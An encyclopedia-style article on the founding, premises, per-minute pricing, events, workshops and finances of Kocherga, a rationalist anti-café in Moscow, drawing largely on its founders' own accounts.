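# The Kocherga anti-café in Moscow: founding, premises and finances

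## The Moscow LessWrong meetups and the decision to open a venue, 2011 to 2015

Kocherga (Russian for a fireplace poker) was a venue in Moscow where visitors paid by the minute. From September 2015 it was also the meeting place of the city's LessWrong community. Vyacheslav (Slava) Matyukhin, a programmer, and Pion Gaibaryan, a philosophy graduate, opened it. The rooms closed during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the project mostly ended after Matyukhin left Russia. Most figures for its attendance and finances come from the founders. The fullest set is in Matyukhin's *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (2018), which was also an appeal for donations.

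### LessWrong, CFAR and the anti-café

LessWrong is an English-language forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded it in March 2009 and seeded it with his own blog posts, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. He grouped the posts into "Sequences", to be read in a set order. The people around the forum call themselves rationalists and have local groups in many cities. They try to improve their judgement and decisions. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* lists cognitive biases, existential risk and Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities that should change with evidence, among their interests.

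Gaibaryan described rationality more simply in *Pion Gaybaryan on Philosophy and Success*, an interview with HSE University, where she had studied. She said that half of it is knowing which tools to use when learning about the world, and the other half is applying that knowledge to real tasks. Her example of a failure was a person who did not get up at seven yesterday or the day before and concludes that doing so is impossible.

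The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US organisation, teaches this second half in multi-day workshops, which the Moscow group took as its model.

An anti-café charges for the time a visitor spends there and provides tea, coffee, snacks and games for free. The format had existed in Moscow for four years when Kocherga opened. The Calvert Journal traces it to Ziferblat ("clock face"), Russia's first anti-café, which Ivan Mitin opened on Pokrovka street in 2011. Michigan Public's *Rubles For Minutes, Not Mochas, At Russian Cafe Chain* (2013) describes how a customer picks a dead alarm clock out of a cabinet as a table marker and a member of staff notes the time. The first hour cost two rubles a minute and each further minute cost one ruble, with no charge after five hours. The most expensive visit therefore cost 360 rubles, about $12 at the time. Mitin's nine Russian branches later drew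 around 30,000 people a month, or about 3,300 each.

Imitators soon appeared. Borodulina (2013), in *Anti-Cafes Develop As Outlets for Youth* for The Moscow Times, reported that anti-cafés in the city charged an average of two rubles a minute and that stiff competition already had owners looking for a speciality. The Wooden Door, on Taganskaya street, presented itself as a multilingual centre and ran speaking clubs. FreeBar People called itself an incubator for startups. Others relied on board games or hosted lectures, craft classes and film festivals.

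A rationalist anti-café was less eccentric in that market than it sounds, and the format gave owners considerable freedom over what kind of place to run. For a student study at HSE, *Производство приватного пространства внутри публичного* ("The production of private space within public space"), Antonova (2015) observed three Moscow anti-cafés, including Ziferblat, for five or six hours at a time. She found that although the three were nominally the same kind of business, each organised its space and regulated people's behaviour differently.

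### Four years in borrowed rooms

The Moscow group first met on 2 July 2011, in a building of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology near Novokuznetskaya metro station. One reader of the announcement, *Less Wrong Moscow 2 Jule 2011* (2011), had studied at the institute and asked how attendees would get past reception. The advice was to say they had come for a seminar. Around 15 people attended. They discussed the meaning of rationality and whether it is rational to choose immortality. According to one participant, the main result was that people interested in rationality and in "AI friendliness" now knew each other.

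The group doesn't seem to have held together very well. Matyukhin, who joined later, names Alexey Turchin and a member known as Yuu among the organisers of 2011 and 2012. Yuu's account of the group begins in May 2012, ten months after the meeting at the institute, with five people at a first meetup. They met at a Subway sandwich restaurant, discussed the Russian translations of the Sequences and made plans. The spring announcements brought in few newcomers. In September Yuu started collecting contact details through an online form and told everyone that the group should practise skills as well as discuss them. That autumn 8 to 10 people came to each meetup, though Yuu was not sure the form was the reason.

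Matyukhin joined in January 2013. He worked at Yandex, the Russian search company, and could offer a room in its offices. The notice for 19 January, *Moscow: Applied Rationality* (2013), announced the move to the Yandex Money office at 16 Lev Tolstoy street. Attendance rose almost at once. By March, Yuu counted 13 people on average and 17 at the latest meetup. Yuu credited the big, comfortable room and new members who had begun to invent their own exercises.

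In April the group tried a weekday evening for beginners in an office called Neúron on the Luzhnetskaya embankment. *Moscow, Applied Rationality for beginners* (2013) announced the same practical exercises as that week's main meetup, in two to two and a half hours. The group still usually met in the Yandex building for the next two and a half years.

Matyukhin, an organiser, estimated four years later that 30 to 40 people, and sometimes 50, were coming to each meetup by mid-2014. He gives no attendance lists, but notices from the time fit his estimates. According to *Moscow meet up* (2014), the organisers split the programme on 8 June 2014 into two parallel streams, which would make little sense for a dozen people.

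### What a meetup consisted of

Eight people attended Matyukhin's first meetup. In a post collected in *All of Slava Matyukhin's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that they covered two common reasoning errors, a puzzle about personal identity, organisational business, and how to bring up rationality at a dentists' conference.

Exercises took up much of the time in that period, and calibration was the most developed. A well-calibrated person is right about as often as they expect to be, so nine in ten of the things they call 90% certain are true. The organiser read out ten questions with numerical answers, such as the wingspan of a Boeing 737, and everyone wrote down a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. Someone whose ranges contained only seven of the ten answers had been overconfident.

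The players then judged ten statements true or false and gave each answer a probability of being correct. In Yuu's worked example, the ten probabilities average 0.73. The player gets six right and three wrong, and a fifty-fifty guess counts as half a point, for a score of 6.5 out of 10, or 0.65. Yuu thought this player seemed well calibrated. A LessWrong reader objected that ten questions are too few to conclude very much. The arithmetic supports the objection, because luck alone would typically shift a perfectly calibrated player's score by about 0.13, more than the 0.08 gap between the average probability and the score in the example. A fairly badly calibrated player could easily get the same result.

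Other exercises needed no scoring. Members picked out words that obscured a text's meaning and rewrote the text without them ("tabooing"), or reconsidered a decision as if someone else had to make it. They also estimated how much an everyday choice would improve if they first gathered more information.

By the summer of 2014 the meetups included more talks. *Moscow meet up* (2014) lists reports for 22 June on paradoxes, nootropics (drugs meant to sharpen thinking), ways of running a discussion and extraterrestrial intelligence. The group then held a discussion, analysed it, and played a round of Fallacymania, a game members had designed about logical fallacies. Two months later, *Regular Moscow Meetup* (Matyukhin, 2014) announced an exercise in spotting biases in texts, a calibration session, and a talk on the thinking errors people make when they build computer clusters. The meetup ran from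 two in the afternoon until seven or eight, with pizza, and board games for those who stayed on.

The group also wanted people to bet on their beliefs. At meetups such as the one in *Moscow, Memory Tricks* (2013), it ran a prediction market, in which participants trade on whether some event will happen. By Matyukhin's account, people quickly lost interest. The group replaced the market with the "yudcoin", a private currency for bets between two people, named after Yudkowsky. The first yudcoins were whatever was cheap and new that week: pasta tubes, buttons or rubber bands. By October 2014 they were visiting cards, according to an exchange under *Moscow meetup* (2014).

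### The setback of late 2014

At the end of 2014 some key members left. Matyukhin calls it "some drama" without giving names or reasons, and nobody else seems to have published an account of it. The departures also ended the group's first serious attempt at a CFAR-style workshop.

The Moscow group had fairly clear reasons to want a workshop of its own. In October 2014 Tara MacAulay, then an intern at CFAR, invited the LessWrong group in St Petersburg to two workshops in England. *CFAR is coming to the UK* (MacAulay, 2014) gave the full price as $3,900 for four days, including a bed, meals and six weeks of follow-up. CFAR offered financial aid, but one St Petersburg member replied that he might not try to get a British visa because he had heard it was so difficult. Yuu had also noted the year before that only a few of the Moscow members spoke English well enough to attend. A workshop in Russian,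 in Moscow, would have removed all of these obstacles.

The meetups continued, and the one on 29 March 2015 had an hour of short talks followed by a long practice session on communication techniques, which Gaibaryan ran. Matyukhin coordinated the meetups and let people in. In *Moscow meetup*, Matyukhin (2015) warned latecomers that they would have to text him and wait until he was free to come down. By the end of May, Yandex's security staff wanted him to meet every visitor in person, and that month the group had to use a different hall because its usual one was taken. The meetups therefore depended on the goodwill of Yandex, his employer, and on his being free to go downstairs. Neither founder gives this as the reason for renting a place of their own, but it may have contributed. Gaibaryan came close to it when she told HSE that the group "meets wherever it can" and that she and Matyukhin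 wanted to give it a space.

Matyukhin gives another motive, writing that Kocherga's original goal was to run workshops. He and Gaibaryan began planning a "rationality hub" in the same months that the first workshop failed, so the venue was partly a second attempt at running workshops.

### Who founded Kocherga

The accounts differ on who founded Kocherga. HSE University calls Gaibaryan "the founder" and, in the profile it attached to the interview, writes that she opened Kocherga in 2015, without mentioning anyone else. Matyukhin writes that "Pion and I" decided to open it. Gaibaryan says that Turchin, by then an occasional speaker there, "also took part in the formation of our space".

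HSE's wording probably deserves the least weight, because the profile belongs to a series about successful HSE graduates and Matyukhin was not its subject. In the interview, Gaibaryan says "Slava and I" when she describes the decision and again when she says who works there full-time. This agrees with Matyukhin's account, and the natural reading is that there were two founders. Turchin's role is less clear, since Gaibaryan does not say what he did and Matyukhin mentions him only as an organiser of the early meetups. He may have helped with the idea for the venue, or only with the community that needed one.

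The two founders also date the decision differently, Matyukhin to the end of 2014 and Gaibaryan to 2015. She remembers an evening over tea when they decided it was time and went to look for a building, and she calls it "simple and sudden". They can both be right if they began discussing the idea in the winter and started searching some months later. They may have told the group on 31 May, although the notice for that date, *Moscow: epistemology, framing, new project announcement* (Matyukhin, 2015), doesn't name the project.

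Gaibaryan had worked at children's learning centres in Rostov-on-Don from 2010 to 2013, then taken a master's degree at HSE with a thesis on the philosophy of education. She gave up a postgraduate place at HSE's Institute of Education because academic life had disappointed her and she realised that she had meant to open the anti-café after graduate school anyway. She drew up a basic plan that set out why they were opening it and how much to spend. The plan was "all in tatters from the very beginning", she said, and they had allowed for that. Many in the community found it hard to start a conversation, and she wanted a place whose rules would make that easier.

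Matyukhin brought more than two years' experience of running meetups, programming skills and the savings that paid for the opening. He started working on Kocherga full-time in 2015, and the two of them lived on what he had saved while at Yandex. He firmly wanted the place to be a community with a "small cult-like following" that kept to the core topics of rationality. Friends told him many times that art, history or music evenings would bring in more people. He agreed, but preferred to keep the narrower focus even if it meant fewer visitors and less income.

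The group was still meeting at Yandex on 2 August 2015. *Regular Moscow meetup* (2015) lists a talk on effective altruism, a formal debate and a guessing game for that day. By August, Matyukhin and Gaibaryan had found a place they could afford to rent.

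## Opening in 2015: the premises and the charge per minute

Gaibaryan and Matyukhin opened Kocherga to the general public in September 2015, in a semi-basement under a block of flats on Bolshaya Dorogomilovskaya street, near Kievskaya metro station. The group's meetups moved there from Yandex. Gaibaryan told HSE University that finding a space in Moscow was "a nightmare" because rents were exorbitant. She and Matyukhin started negotiating their rent after four or five months, so probably in early 2016, but she doesn't mention the result.

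### The money and the name

The savings that paid for the opening came from a stock-option bonus that Yandex had given Matyukhin. In *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* he put the bonus's total value at about $50,000 to $100,000. Neither founder has published what the opening cost. The same money covered most of the losses that followed, and he wrote in 2018 that Kocherga had been able to exist for three years because of it. He ran the business as a sole proprietor, so he was legally liable for its debts with everything he owned.

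The name refers to the "Wittgenstein's poker" incident, a quarrel between the philosophers Karl Popper and Ludwig Wittgenstein in October 1946. Popper was giving a talk to a Cambridge philosophy club chaired by Wittgenstein, who argued with him while holding a poker from the fireplace. By Popper's account, Wittgenstein demanded an example of a moral rule, Popper answered that one should not threaten visiting lecturers with pokers, and Wittgenstein threw the poker down and walked out. Others in the room remembered it differently, and some thought Wittgenstein had left before Popper made the remark. Matyukhin mentions the incident without explaining why they chose it, though the Moscow group already held debates in a format named after Popper.

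### Four rooms in a semi-basement

Kocherga had four rooms with a combined area of 106 square metres. The Lecture Room, the largest at 50 square metres, held 20 people comfortably and 30 to 40 when necessary.

The GEB Room measured 30 square metres and had a portrait of the mathematician Kurt Gödel, a picture by M. C. Escher and music by Bach on its walls. The initials stand for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book about self-reference and the mind. Gaibaryan said the room also had books on regularities in mathematics, art and music.

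The 17-square-metre Chinese Room already had Chinese-style wallpaper when the founders moved in, and Matyukhin wrote that they couldn't pass up the opportunity. The name is a joke about a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle used it to argue that a computer could run the right program and still understand nothing.

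The smallest room, the Summer Room, was 9 square metres. The founders had planned it before they started looking for premises. They had read that bright light helps against depression, and Gaibaryan thought that many of the "rational nerds" she knew were depressed. They put in plants and metal-halide lamps, which are much brighter than household bulbs. Visitors could read books from the philosophy library there.

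In 2018 Matyukhin considered the air conditioning the worst fault of the premises. He described it as barely tolerable and thought it was probably driving some visitors away. People noticed the air more often on crowded days. An upgrade would have cost around $5,000, which he didn't have.

The second problem was that the largest room held only 40 people, so he had to reject some bigger talks and conferences. Before the group left Yandex, up to 50 people had come to a single meetup there in 2014, more than Kocherga could hold. Kocherga's organisers made up for this by holding more events.

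The premises also had smaller defects. The couches were ragged, the paint needed work, and Kocherga sometimes lacked the money or the people for repairs. The couches folded out, but nobody could stay overnight because there was no shower or proper kitchen. Matyukhin also worried that the building's residents might mistake Kocherga for an illegal hostel and get it evicted.

### The lease and the question of a move

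The lease ran from year to year, and by 2018 the landlord was trying to sell the premises but was in no hurry. Matyukhin hoped a new owner would keep renting to Kocherga, but he could not count on it. He called the sale an "existential risk" that he had no good way to solve, since he could not afford to move or to buy the premises.

The full price was about $250,000. Rent was then $3,500 a month, so buying looks like a good bargain, as the saved rent would have covered the price in roughly six years, before interest and repairs. The obstacle was the money needed upfront. Matyukhin wrote that he would seriously consider a mortgage only if he had at least $100,000 in hand.

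The short lease also helps explain why the rooms stayed shabby. Matyukhin pointed out that an owner could pay for a major renovation without worrying about long-term returns. As a tenant, he might have spent $5,000 on air conditioning and then lost the premises within the year.

He hoped to find a venue with more space, better air and natural light, but Kocherga appears never to have moved. The earliest notice with a street address, *Games in Kocherga club*, is for an evening on 20 January 2016 and gives the address as Bolshaya Dorogomilovskaya 5, building 2. *Moscow meetup*, for 13 March 2016, and *Moscow*, for 29 January 2017, give the same address, as does Alexander230 (2019), *Games in Kocherga club*, for a games night on 27 February 2019. (Alexander230 is the LessWrong name of one of the members who developed Fallacymania.) There is no dated address for the first four months, but Matyukhin's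 history of the venue mentions only one set of premises from the search in 2015 to the summer of 2018.

One of Matyukhin's LessWrong posts announces a meetup at the same address on 1 January 2020, but it is not evidence of where Kocherga was in 2020. The post is a standing announcement for all the regular meetups, and it appears in the list of his posts between one from early 2017 and the 2018 appeal. He probably wrote it in that period and chose a distant date to keep it visible.

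The other notice, *Moscow LW meetup in "Nauchka" library* (2019), invited people in August 2019 to six hours of games in a library near Paveletskaya metro station. It doesn't mention Kocherga, and the group could have met in the library while its usual venue stayed open. No other address for Kocherga is on record, so it most likely stayed in the semi-basement until the rooms closed during the pandemic.

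### A visit by the minute

A receptionist met each visitor and opened an "order", which recorded the time of arrival. The visitor took either a personal club card or a guest card, then closed the order on leaving and paid for the time spent there. There was no extra charge for refreshments, games or the rationality events. By 2018 Kocherga also had two PlayStation consoles, which Matyukhin had long resisted because he associated them with ordinary anti-cafés.

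The charge was 2 rubles a minute when Gaibaryan spoke to HSE, the same as the average Borodulina had reported for Moscow's anti-cafés in 2013. By 2018 it was 2.5 rubles, or about $0.04. At that rate, the three hours scheduled for the games night in February 2019 would have cost a visitor 450 rubles, or about $7. Neither founder mentions a maximum charge like the one at Ziferblat.

Regulars could buy a monthly pass for $40 to $80 instead. At $0.04 a minute, the cheapest pass paid for itself after about 17 hours in a month and the most expensive after about 33. Someone who came only for a three-hour meetup every Sunday would have spent less by paying per minute. The passes suited people who used the rooms for work.

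Some visitors came only to work. Gaibaryan said that students came back from their holidays in September and sat there "for days", and that project groups came during exams and got a discount. Tutors also got a discount.

The charge also kept visitor numbers down, and Matyukhin defended it for that reason. He compared Kocherga with Berkeley REACH, a rationalist community space in California that did not charge for visits. He accepted that a fee put off some potential members, but it paid part of the rent and let him stay open to the general public. Without a fee, he expected the rooms to fill with people looking for a free place to work, and he would then have needed some other barrier. This seems plausible for a warm room with free coffee in central Moscow, although he had never tried running Kocherga without a fee and had never visited REACH.

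Club cards were optional. Holders received yudcoins on every visit and could exchange them for a small discount. The yudcoin had begun as a currency for bets between members, and when Kocherga opened, the founders had it printed on cards, which Gaibaryan described as loyalty cards. Neither founder gives the value of a yudcoin in rubles, so the size of the discount is unknown.

In return, a club card let Kocherga track the same person across visits, which guest cards did not. Matyukhin planned to use the records to calculate how many people kept coming back, but had not done so by 2018. He had written a web page that showed how many visitors were currently in the rooms and named any club members among them who had agreed to appear. Another page let people book a room without calling or messaging. On a third, visitors compared cookies in pairs, and Matyukhin and others fitted statistical models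 to the votes to find out which cookies people preferred.

Kocherga employed six or seven receptionists, who tracked visitors' time, cleaned and answered the phone. Not all were committed rationalists, but Matyukhin wrote that most had at least some interest in rationality. Charging by the minute more or less required receptionists, since somebody had to open and close the orders whenever Kocherga was open.

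Gaibaryan described the clients as introverts, some of them "partly autistic", and said that she and Matyukhin had observed them before opening. Visitors could wear badges with letters that showed how they wanted to interact. A "P" meant the wearer was ready for "physical collaboration", in HSE's translation, and a red letter meant the wearer did not want to be disturbed. Matyukhin did not mention the badges in his 2018 account, so they may not have lasted.

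### Gaibaryan's break-even

Gaibaryan gave HSE the earliest known figures for what Kocherga needed to earn. Rent, wages and bills came to about 300,000 rubles, and Kocherga needed 50 visitors a day to cover them. She didn't say what period the costs covered, but only a month makes sense.

HSE did not date its interview with Gaibaryan, but it probably came out in the winter of 2016–17, when Kocherga was a little over a year old. *Tag «success builder»*, HSE's index of the series, places it after an interview with Mikael Yan and before one with Ilya Flaks. HSE filed the pictures for those two interviews on 17 November 2016 and 22 February 2017. Gaibaryan may have given hers some months before it came out, since she spoke of paid training as something Kocherga could consider in future, whereas Matyukhin counts four workshops in 2016.

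Her two figures imply that visitors had to spend an average of 200 rubles a visit, enough for 100 minutes at 2 rubles a minute. Fifty visitors a day for 30 days make 1,500 visits, and they had to bring in 300,000 rubles.

A hundred minutes is about the length of a lecture with questions, and Gaibaryan said a lecture cost a visitor around 200 rubles. Kocherga could cover its costs if 50 people a day each stayed about that long. If the average visit had lasted only an hour, each would have brought in 120 rubles, and Kocherga would have needed 83 visitors a day. Matyukhin wrote that he knew the average length of a visit from the orders, but he did not publish it.

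The premises had enough space for fifty visits a day. At 100 minutes each, these add up to about 83 hours, or an average of about seven people in the rooms over a twelve-hour day. The difficulty was getting that many people to come every day, including ordinary weekdays without a popular speaker. Even in 2018, Matyukhin reported about 1,000 visits a month, a third fewer than the 1,500 in Gaibaryan's estimate.

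The real threshold was probably higher than 50, because passes and discounts reduced what some visitors paid per minute. The 300,000 rubles also probably included no pay for either founder, since they were still living on Matyukhin's savings. Kocherga did not pay its lecturers at the time either, although Gaibaryan wanted to find a way to pay them without overcharging the audience. She called Kocherga "an anti-business" and thought it unrealistic to expect a profit at 2 rubles a minute. The later rise to 2.5 rubles would have cut the necessary visit from 100 minutes to 80 if costs had stayed the same.

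## Income and costs by 2018: visits, events and workshops

Matyukhin published Kocherga's accounts in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* in August 2018, when the venue had been open for almost three years and was still losing money. The figures are his own estimates for an average month. He was asking for donations, so he had a reason to show a shortfall, but he also wanted donors to believe that the shortfall would soon end.

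| Item | Dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Rent | 3,500 |
| Salaries (receptionists and one full-time manager) | 1,700 |
| Matyukhin's living expenses | 1,000 |
| Taxes | 900 |
| Supplies (coffee, tea, cookies, paper, markers) | 800 |
| Repairs and new purchases | 500 |
| Cleaning | 300 |
| **Total costs** | **8,700** |
| Time revenue | 5,000–5,500 |
| Workshops and other training | 1,500–3,500 |
| **Total income, as Matyukhin gives it** | **6,000–9,000** |

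He was unsure of the tax figure, and he estimated an 80% chance that total costs were between $7,500 and $10,000. The two income lines add up to at least $6,500, so the lower total of $6,000 reflects either rounding or a month with unusually little training.

Matyukhin put the loss at $1,000 to $3,000 a month and wrote that it was shrinking. In 2017 he considered a monthly loss of $1,500 normal and $3,000 bad. A year later he considered $1,500 bad and about $500 acceptable. His range therefore probably describes the preceding year or more better than the summer of 2018.

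The costs include Matyukhin's living expenses because he took no salary. Without them, Kocherga would have lost $0 to $2,000 a month, but someone would still have had to do his work.

### How many visits were missing

Kocherga had about 1,000 visits a month, or 33 a day, from at least 150 different people, counting only those with club cards. Time revenue averaged $5.00 to $5.50 a visit, enough for a little over two hours at $0.04 a minute. Monthly passes make this estimate of visit length less precise, but if it is roughly right, the four rooms held an average of about six people over a twelve-hour day.

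Each visit also used about $0.80 of supplies, which left roughly $4.45 from each extra visitor. Kocherga needed about 225 more visits a month to cover a monthly loss of $1,000, and about 675 to cover $3,000. This was 8 to 22 more visitors a day, for a total of 41 to 56. Tax on the extra income would have raised these numbers slightly. Covering the $500 loss that Matyukhin had come to accept would have taken only about four more visitors a day.

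Gaibaryan's earlier estimate of 50 visitors a day falls within that range, but partly by coincidence, because she assumed that the charge for time would be the only income. To cover all the costs in the 2018 accounts from that charge alone, Kocherga would have needed about 1,775 visits a month, or 59 a day. Costs had also risen, with rent, salaries, cleaning and supplies coming to about 394,000 rubles a month at Matyukhin's exchange rate, compared with her figure of 300,000.

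The losses fit what Matyukhin wrote about his savings. Losing $1,000 to $3,000 a month for 36 months comes to $36,000 to $108,000. His bonus from Yandex was worth $50,000 to $100,000, and he had spent some of it on the opening. Losing $3,000 every month would have exceeded the whole bonus, while losing $1,500 a month would have come to $54,000. By August 2018 he had two or three months of cash left, and at some points in the month he had none. He believed Kocherga could break even within a few months, but he had been overconfident about this in both previous years and no longer trusted his predictions.

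The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that supported Kocherga in spring 2019, nevertheless called the anti-café "financially self-sustaining" in its grant write-up, *April 2019* (2019). This is hard to reconcile with the accounts. In February 2019, Matyukhin described the place as "still financially troubled" in *Kocherga's leaflet* (2019), and in his application he asked the fund for help with current expenses until Kocherga became profitable. The fund may have meant only that Kocherga had survived without large outside donors, which was true only because one of its founders had been funding it.

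### Events and what they earned

Kocherga held 45 public events in June 2018, and 40 to 50 in a typical month. Most earned money only from the hourly fee people paid to be there. Smaller events drew three to five people, and larger ones 20 to 30. At $2.40 an hour, a two-hour practice session for four people would have brought in about $19, and a talk of the same length for 25 people about $120.

The Long-Term Future Fund put event attendance at roughly 100 a week. If that was also true in 2018, events accounted for about 430 of the 1,000 monthly visits, and the rest, more than half, were by people who came to work, play or talk.

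Lectures, which brought in about 200 rubles a visitor, seem to have been more frequent early on. Gaibaryan told HSE University that she had found three possible speakers for every week of the next six months. Kocherga's guests included the science journalist Asya Kazantseva and the astrophysicist Sergei Popov. By 2018 Kocherga hosted one or two outside talks a week. Matyukhin valued them mainly as a way to reach people who were not yet rationalists, some of whom later joined the community.

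A few events had a fixed price. Alina Gorbatova and Alexander Popov (2017) charged 900 rubles for *Хогвартс и рациональное мышление* ("Hogwarts and Rational Thinking"), a role-playing game for 6 to 18 people held at Kocherga on a Saturday in April 2017. The ticket included tea, biscuits and four hours in the anti-café, which would have cost 480 to 600 rubles at the per-minute rate. A full game took in 16,200 rubles, but the announcement doesn't include the split between the organisers and Kocherga.

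The programme had grown quickly. Around the end of 2016, Matyukhin listed a Sunday slot that rotated between general meetups, lectures for beginners and effective altruism. He also listed Friday "dojos" for practising a single skill, a new Monday group reading the Sequences, and monthly games. Together these made about 14 events a month, not counting guest lectures and workshops.

The sample week he published in 2018 lists nine events. On Monday there was a dojo on premortems, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and ask why, and a mathematics seminar on combinatorics. Tuesday's event was on street epistemology. On Wednesday Viktoria Valikova gave a talk about the Health&Help project, and others played Fallacymania. Thursday's session was on nonviolent communication, a method of talking about needs and feelings without blame, and the Sequences readers now met on Friday.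 Saturday's talk was on changing one's emotions by reinterpreting a situation. The Sunday meetup covered a checklist of CFAR's rationality habits, the Great Depression and decision theory.

Street epistemology was the largest regular event, with about 20 people every week. Participants asked each other about a belief, how confident they were in it and what might change their minds. It began as an exercise in pairs at the LessWrong meetups, and in 2017 two members proposed making it a separate event. Matyukhin thought outsiders often found it more approachable than LessWrong, partly because its usual subjects were religion and pseudoscience.

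Volunteers ran much of the events programme. Several people shared the work of running the Sunday meetups, and Matyukhin led the dojos for two years before handing them over. After he ran two one-day trainings in nonviolent communication, one man offered to hold weekly sessions and ran them for more than a year. Matyukhin also wrote software that posted each event to three websites and made the announcement images. It cut the work per event from 20–30 minutes to about five, saving him 11 to 19 hours a month at 45 events a month.

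### The events Kocherga turned away

Matyukhin described a typical anti-café's calendar as board games, checkers, Mafia, a film club and a poetry night. Kocherga had a shelf of board games but held no general board-game evenings. It also turned down art classes, poetry evenings and yoga when outsiders proposed them, though Matyukhin might have made an exception for a known member.

The friends who wanted art or music evenings feared that Kocherga would fail because its interests were so obscure, and some felt excluded from discussions that assumed mathematics. Matyukhin had this argument dozens of times. He answered that popular events would gradually turn Kocherga into an ordinary anti-café. He also argued that an unusual programme attracted a larger share of the people he wanted, and that a firm rule was easier to defend than case-by-case decisions.

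Matyukhin never tried the alternative, so it is uncertain how much income Kocherga lost because of the policy. Covering a $1,000 loss would have taken about 11 more evenings a month with 20 paying visitors each, and a $3,000 loss would have taken 34. Eleven seems possible in a city the size of Moscow, but 34 would have meant a popular event every night, in the same rooms as the existing events. Matyukhin didn't blame the policy for most of the losses. The rooms were not yet overcrowded, and he thought Kocherga could have worked harder to find people who suited it.

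He may have relaxed a little later. In February 2019, someone asked under *Games in Kocherga club* whether there were meetups in English, and he replied that Kocherga had an English club every Saturday. Anti-cafés often ran language clubs, but this one could equally have been for rationalists who wanted to practise.

### Workshops

Gaibaryan had told HSE University that Kocherga could make real money only from paid training and lectures. The 2018 accounts largely support her claim. Fees for visitors' time fell $3,200 to $3,700 short of monthly costs, and training income in a good month nearly covered the gap.

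The usual workshop lasted two days. Matyukhin and his colleagues put the curriculum together mostly from online posts about CFAR's techniques and from the original research, as he had never attended a CFAR workshop. The first day covered:

- goal factoring, which means listing what an activity is for and looking for better ways to achieve each part;
- the "inner simulator", or using one's intuitive expectations to test a plan;
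- premortems;
- expected utility, a theory of how a consistent person would choose between gambles, along with research on how people actually choose.

On the second day participants practised tying a new habit to a specific cue, worked on tasks they kept avoiding, and tried to settle conflicts between their own motives. They also learned Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, which Matyukhin had heard CFAR left out. In the winter of 2017–18 a former CFAR participant gave him CFAR's handbook. In his judgement, it covered the same topics as his own course, which he had assembled second-hand, and contradicted nothing he taught.

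Kocherga ran four workshops in 2016, seven in 2017 (one of them in St Petersburg) and four more by August 2018. It also held three courses that spread the same material over three weeks, with homework. More than 150 people had completed a workshop or course, an average of 8 to 10 each time. Attendance at a workshop ranged from 6 to 15. Companies bought three trainings in 2017 and one in 2018, at prices Matyukhin did not publish. Kocherga also ran an experimental course for executives.

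In 2018 he doubled the workshop price from $160 to $320 (20,000 rubles) per person and noticed no significant drop in sales. He doubted that he could raise it much further, although it was still far below the $3,900 CFAR charged for four days in England, including bed and meals. One or two students in each group came free or at a large discount, so a workshop for ten would have brought in about $2,600 to $2,900 at the new price and half that at the old one.

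The price increase probably explains much of the improvement in Kocherga's finances. Matyukhin held about one training a month in 2018, so the higher price could have added about $1,300 in a typical month, while the loss he considered normal had fallen by about $1,000. Visits also helped. July 2018 was the best month yet for time revenue, although summer was usually slow.

One full-price workshop participant brought in as much money as 61 average visits. A poetry evening for 20 strangers would have earned about $105, a third of the price of one workshop place. If the narrow programme persuaded even a few more people a year to take a workshop, it made up for the income lost from many such evenings. Matyukhin did not make this argument, and he had no figures on how many workshop participants had first come to an ordinary event.

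He hoped to teach 300 to 500 people a year with a team of 8 to 10 instructors. At $320 each, 300 students a year would have brought in $8,000 a month, nearly enough to cover Kocherga's running costs. But the workshops had produced 150 graduates in under three years, or about 60 a year, so he would have needed at least five times as many students at a price he already thought was near the limit.

### Hiring out rooms

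Kocherga also let groups use its space for their own purposes, but the accounts have no separate line for this income. Gaibaryan said student project groups were profitable even at a discount. She later became a trainer at a school of systems management, which then held its courses at Kocherga. In 2018 Kocherga hosted a conference on critical thinking.

Neither founder gave a price for a room or said what the school paid. Groups that paid by the minute would have appeared under time revenue, and Matyukhin may have counted other hire fees there or under training, so any estimate of room hire's share of income would be a guess.

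### Cafés and Berkeley REACH

Matyukhin thought anti-cafés were a poor business even when run well. He estimated that an ordinary café took $10 to $20 from a customer in one or two hours, or about $10 an hour, while an anti-café took $2 to $2.50 an hour. Both compete for the same premises, so rents settle at a level that ordinary cafés can afford but anti-cafés barely can. Kocherga's rent alone took 64 to 70% of its revenue from charging visitors for time.

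The comparison somewhat overstates the café's advantage, because a café buys ingredients and pays cooks out of its $10, whereas Kocherga spent only $0.80 a visit on supplies. Still, if the café spent half its income on food and kitchen staff, it would have twice as much per hour left for rent as Kocherga charged in total.

He wrote that other anti-cafés survived by cutting prices and filling their rooms with school students who came to play video games. Some years earlier, the first hour at Ziferblat had cost 120 rubles, compared with 150 at Kocherga in 2018, and Ziferblat's branches had averaged more than three times as many visitors as Kocherga.

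Unlike Kocherga, Berkeley REACH let people in for free. Its founder, Sarah Spikes, rented the ground floor of a shared house in March 2018 for $4,500 a month, at first with her own money. In *Reflections on Berkeley REACH* (2018), she asked visitors to pay what they could and suggested $5 to $10 for an event they found valuable, which was at least as much as an average visit to Kocherga cost. REACH let open events use the space for free and charged private ones around $100 for the main room. It also had two guest rooms.

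Fewer people used REACH than Kocherga. Spikes counted 50 guests at REACH in one week in late April and knew that she had missed some. Based on that one count, REACH's rent came to about $21 a visit, compared with $3.50 at Kocherga. REACH held three to six events a week, while Kocherga held nine or ten. However, REACH was only two months old, and Kocherga had had three years to build up its numbers.

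The landlord then raised the rent to $6,000. In *Last chance to fund the Berkeley REACH*, Wild, Alexanian and Arnold (2018) gave supporters two days to close a gap of $2,260 a month. Pledges reached $5,000 a month, the minimum for signing a lease, although REACH needed about $6,600 to be sustainable. One commenter suggested a rationalist coffee shop instead and named Kocherga as a place where the idea apparently worked. Kocherga's visitors did pay about $5,000 a month for their time, which in Moscow was roughly enough for the rent and staff.

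## Donations, the 2019 grant and the closure

Matyukhin's savings covered most of Kocherga's losses, but from 2017 other people helped. That year a crowdfunding campaign raised $7,000, and in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* he described the response as very positive. The money would have covered less than five months of losses at $1,500 a month, the level he then considered normal.

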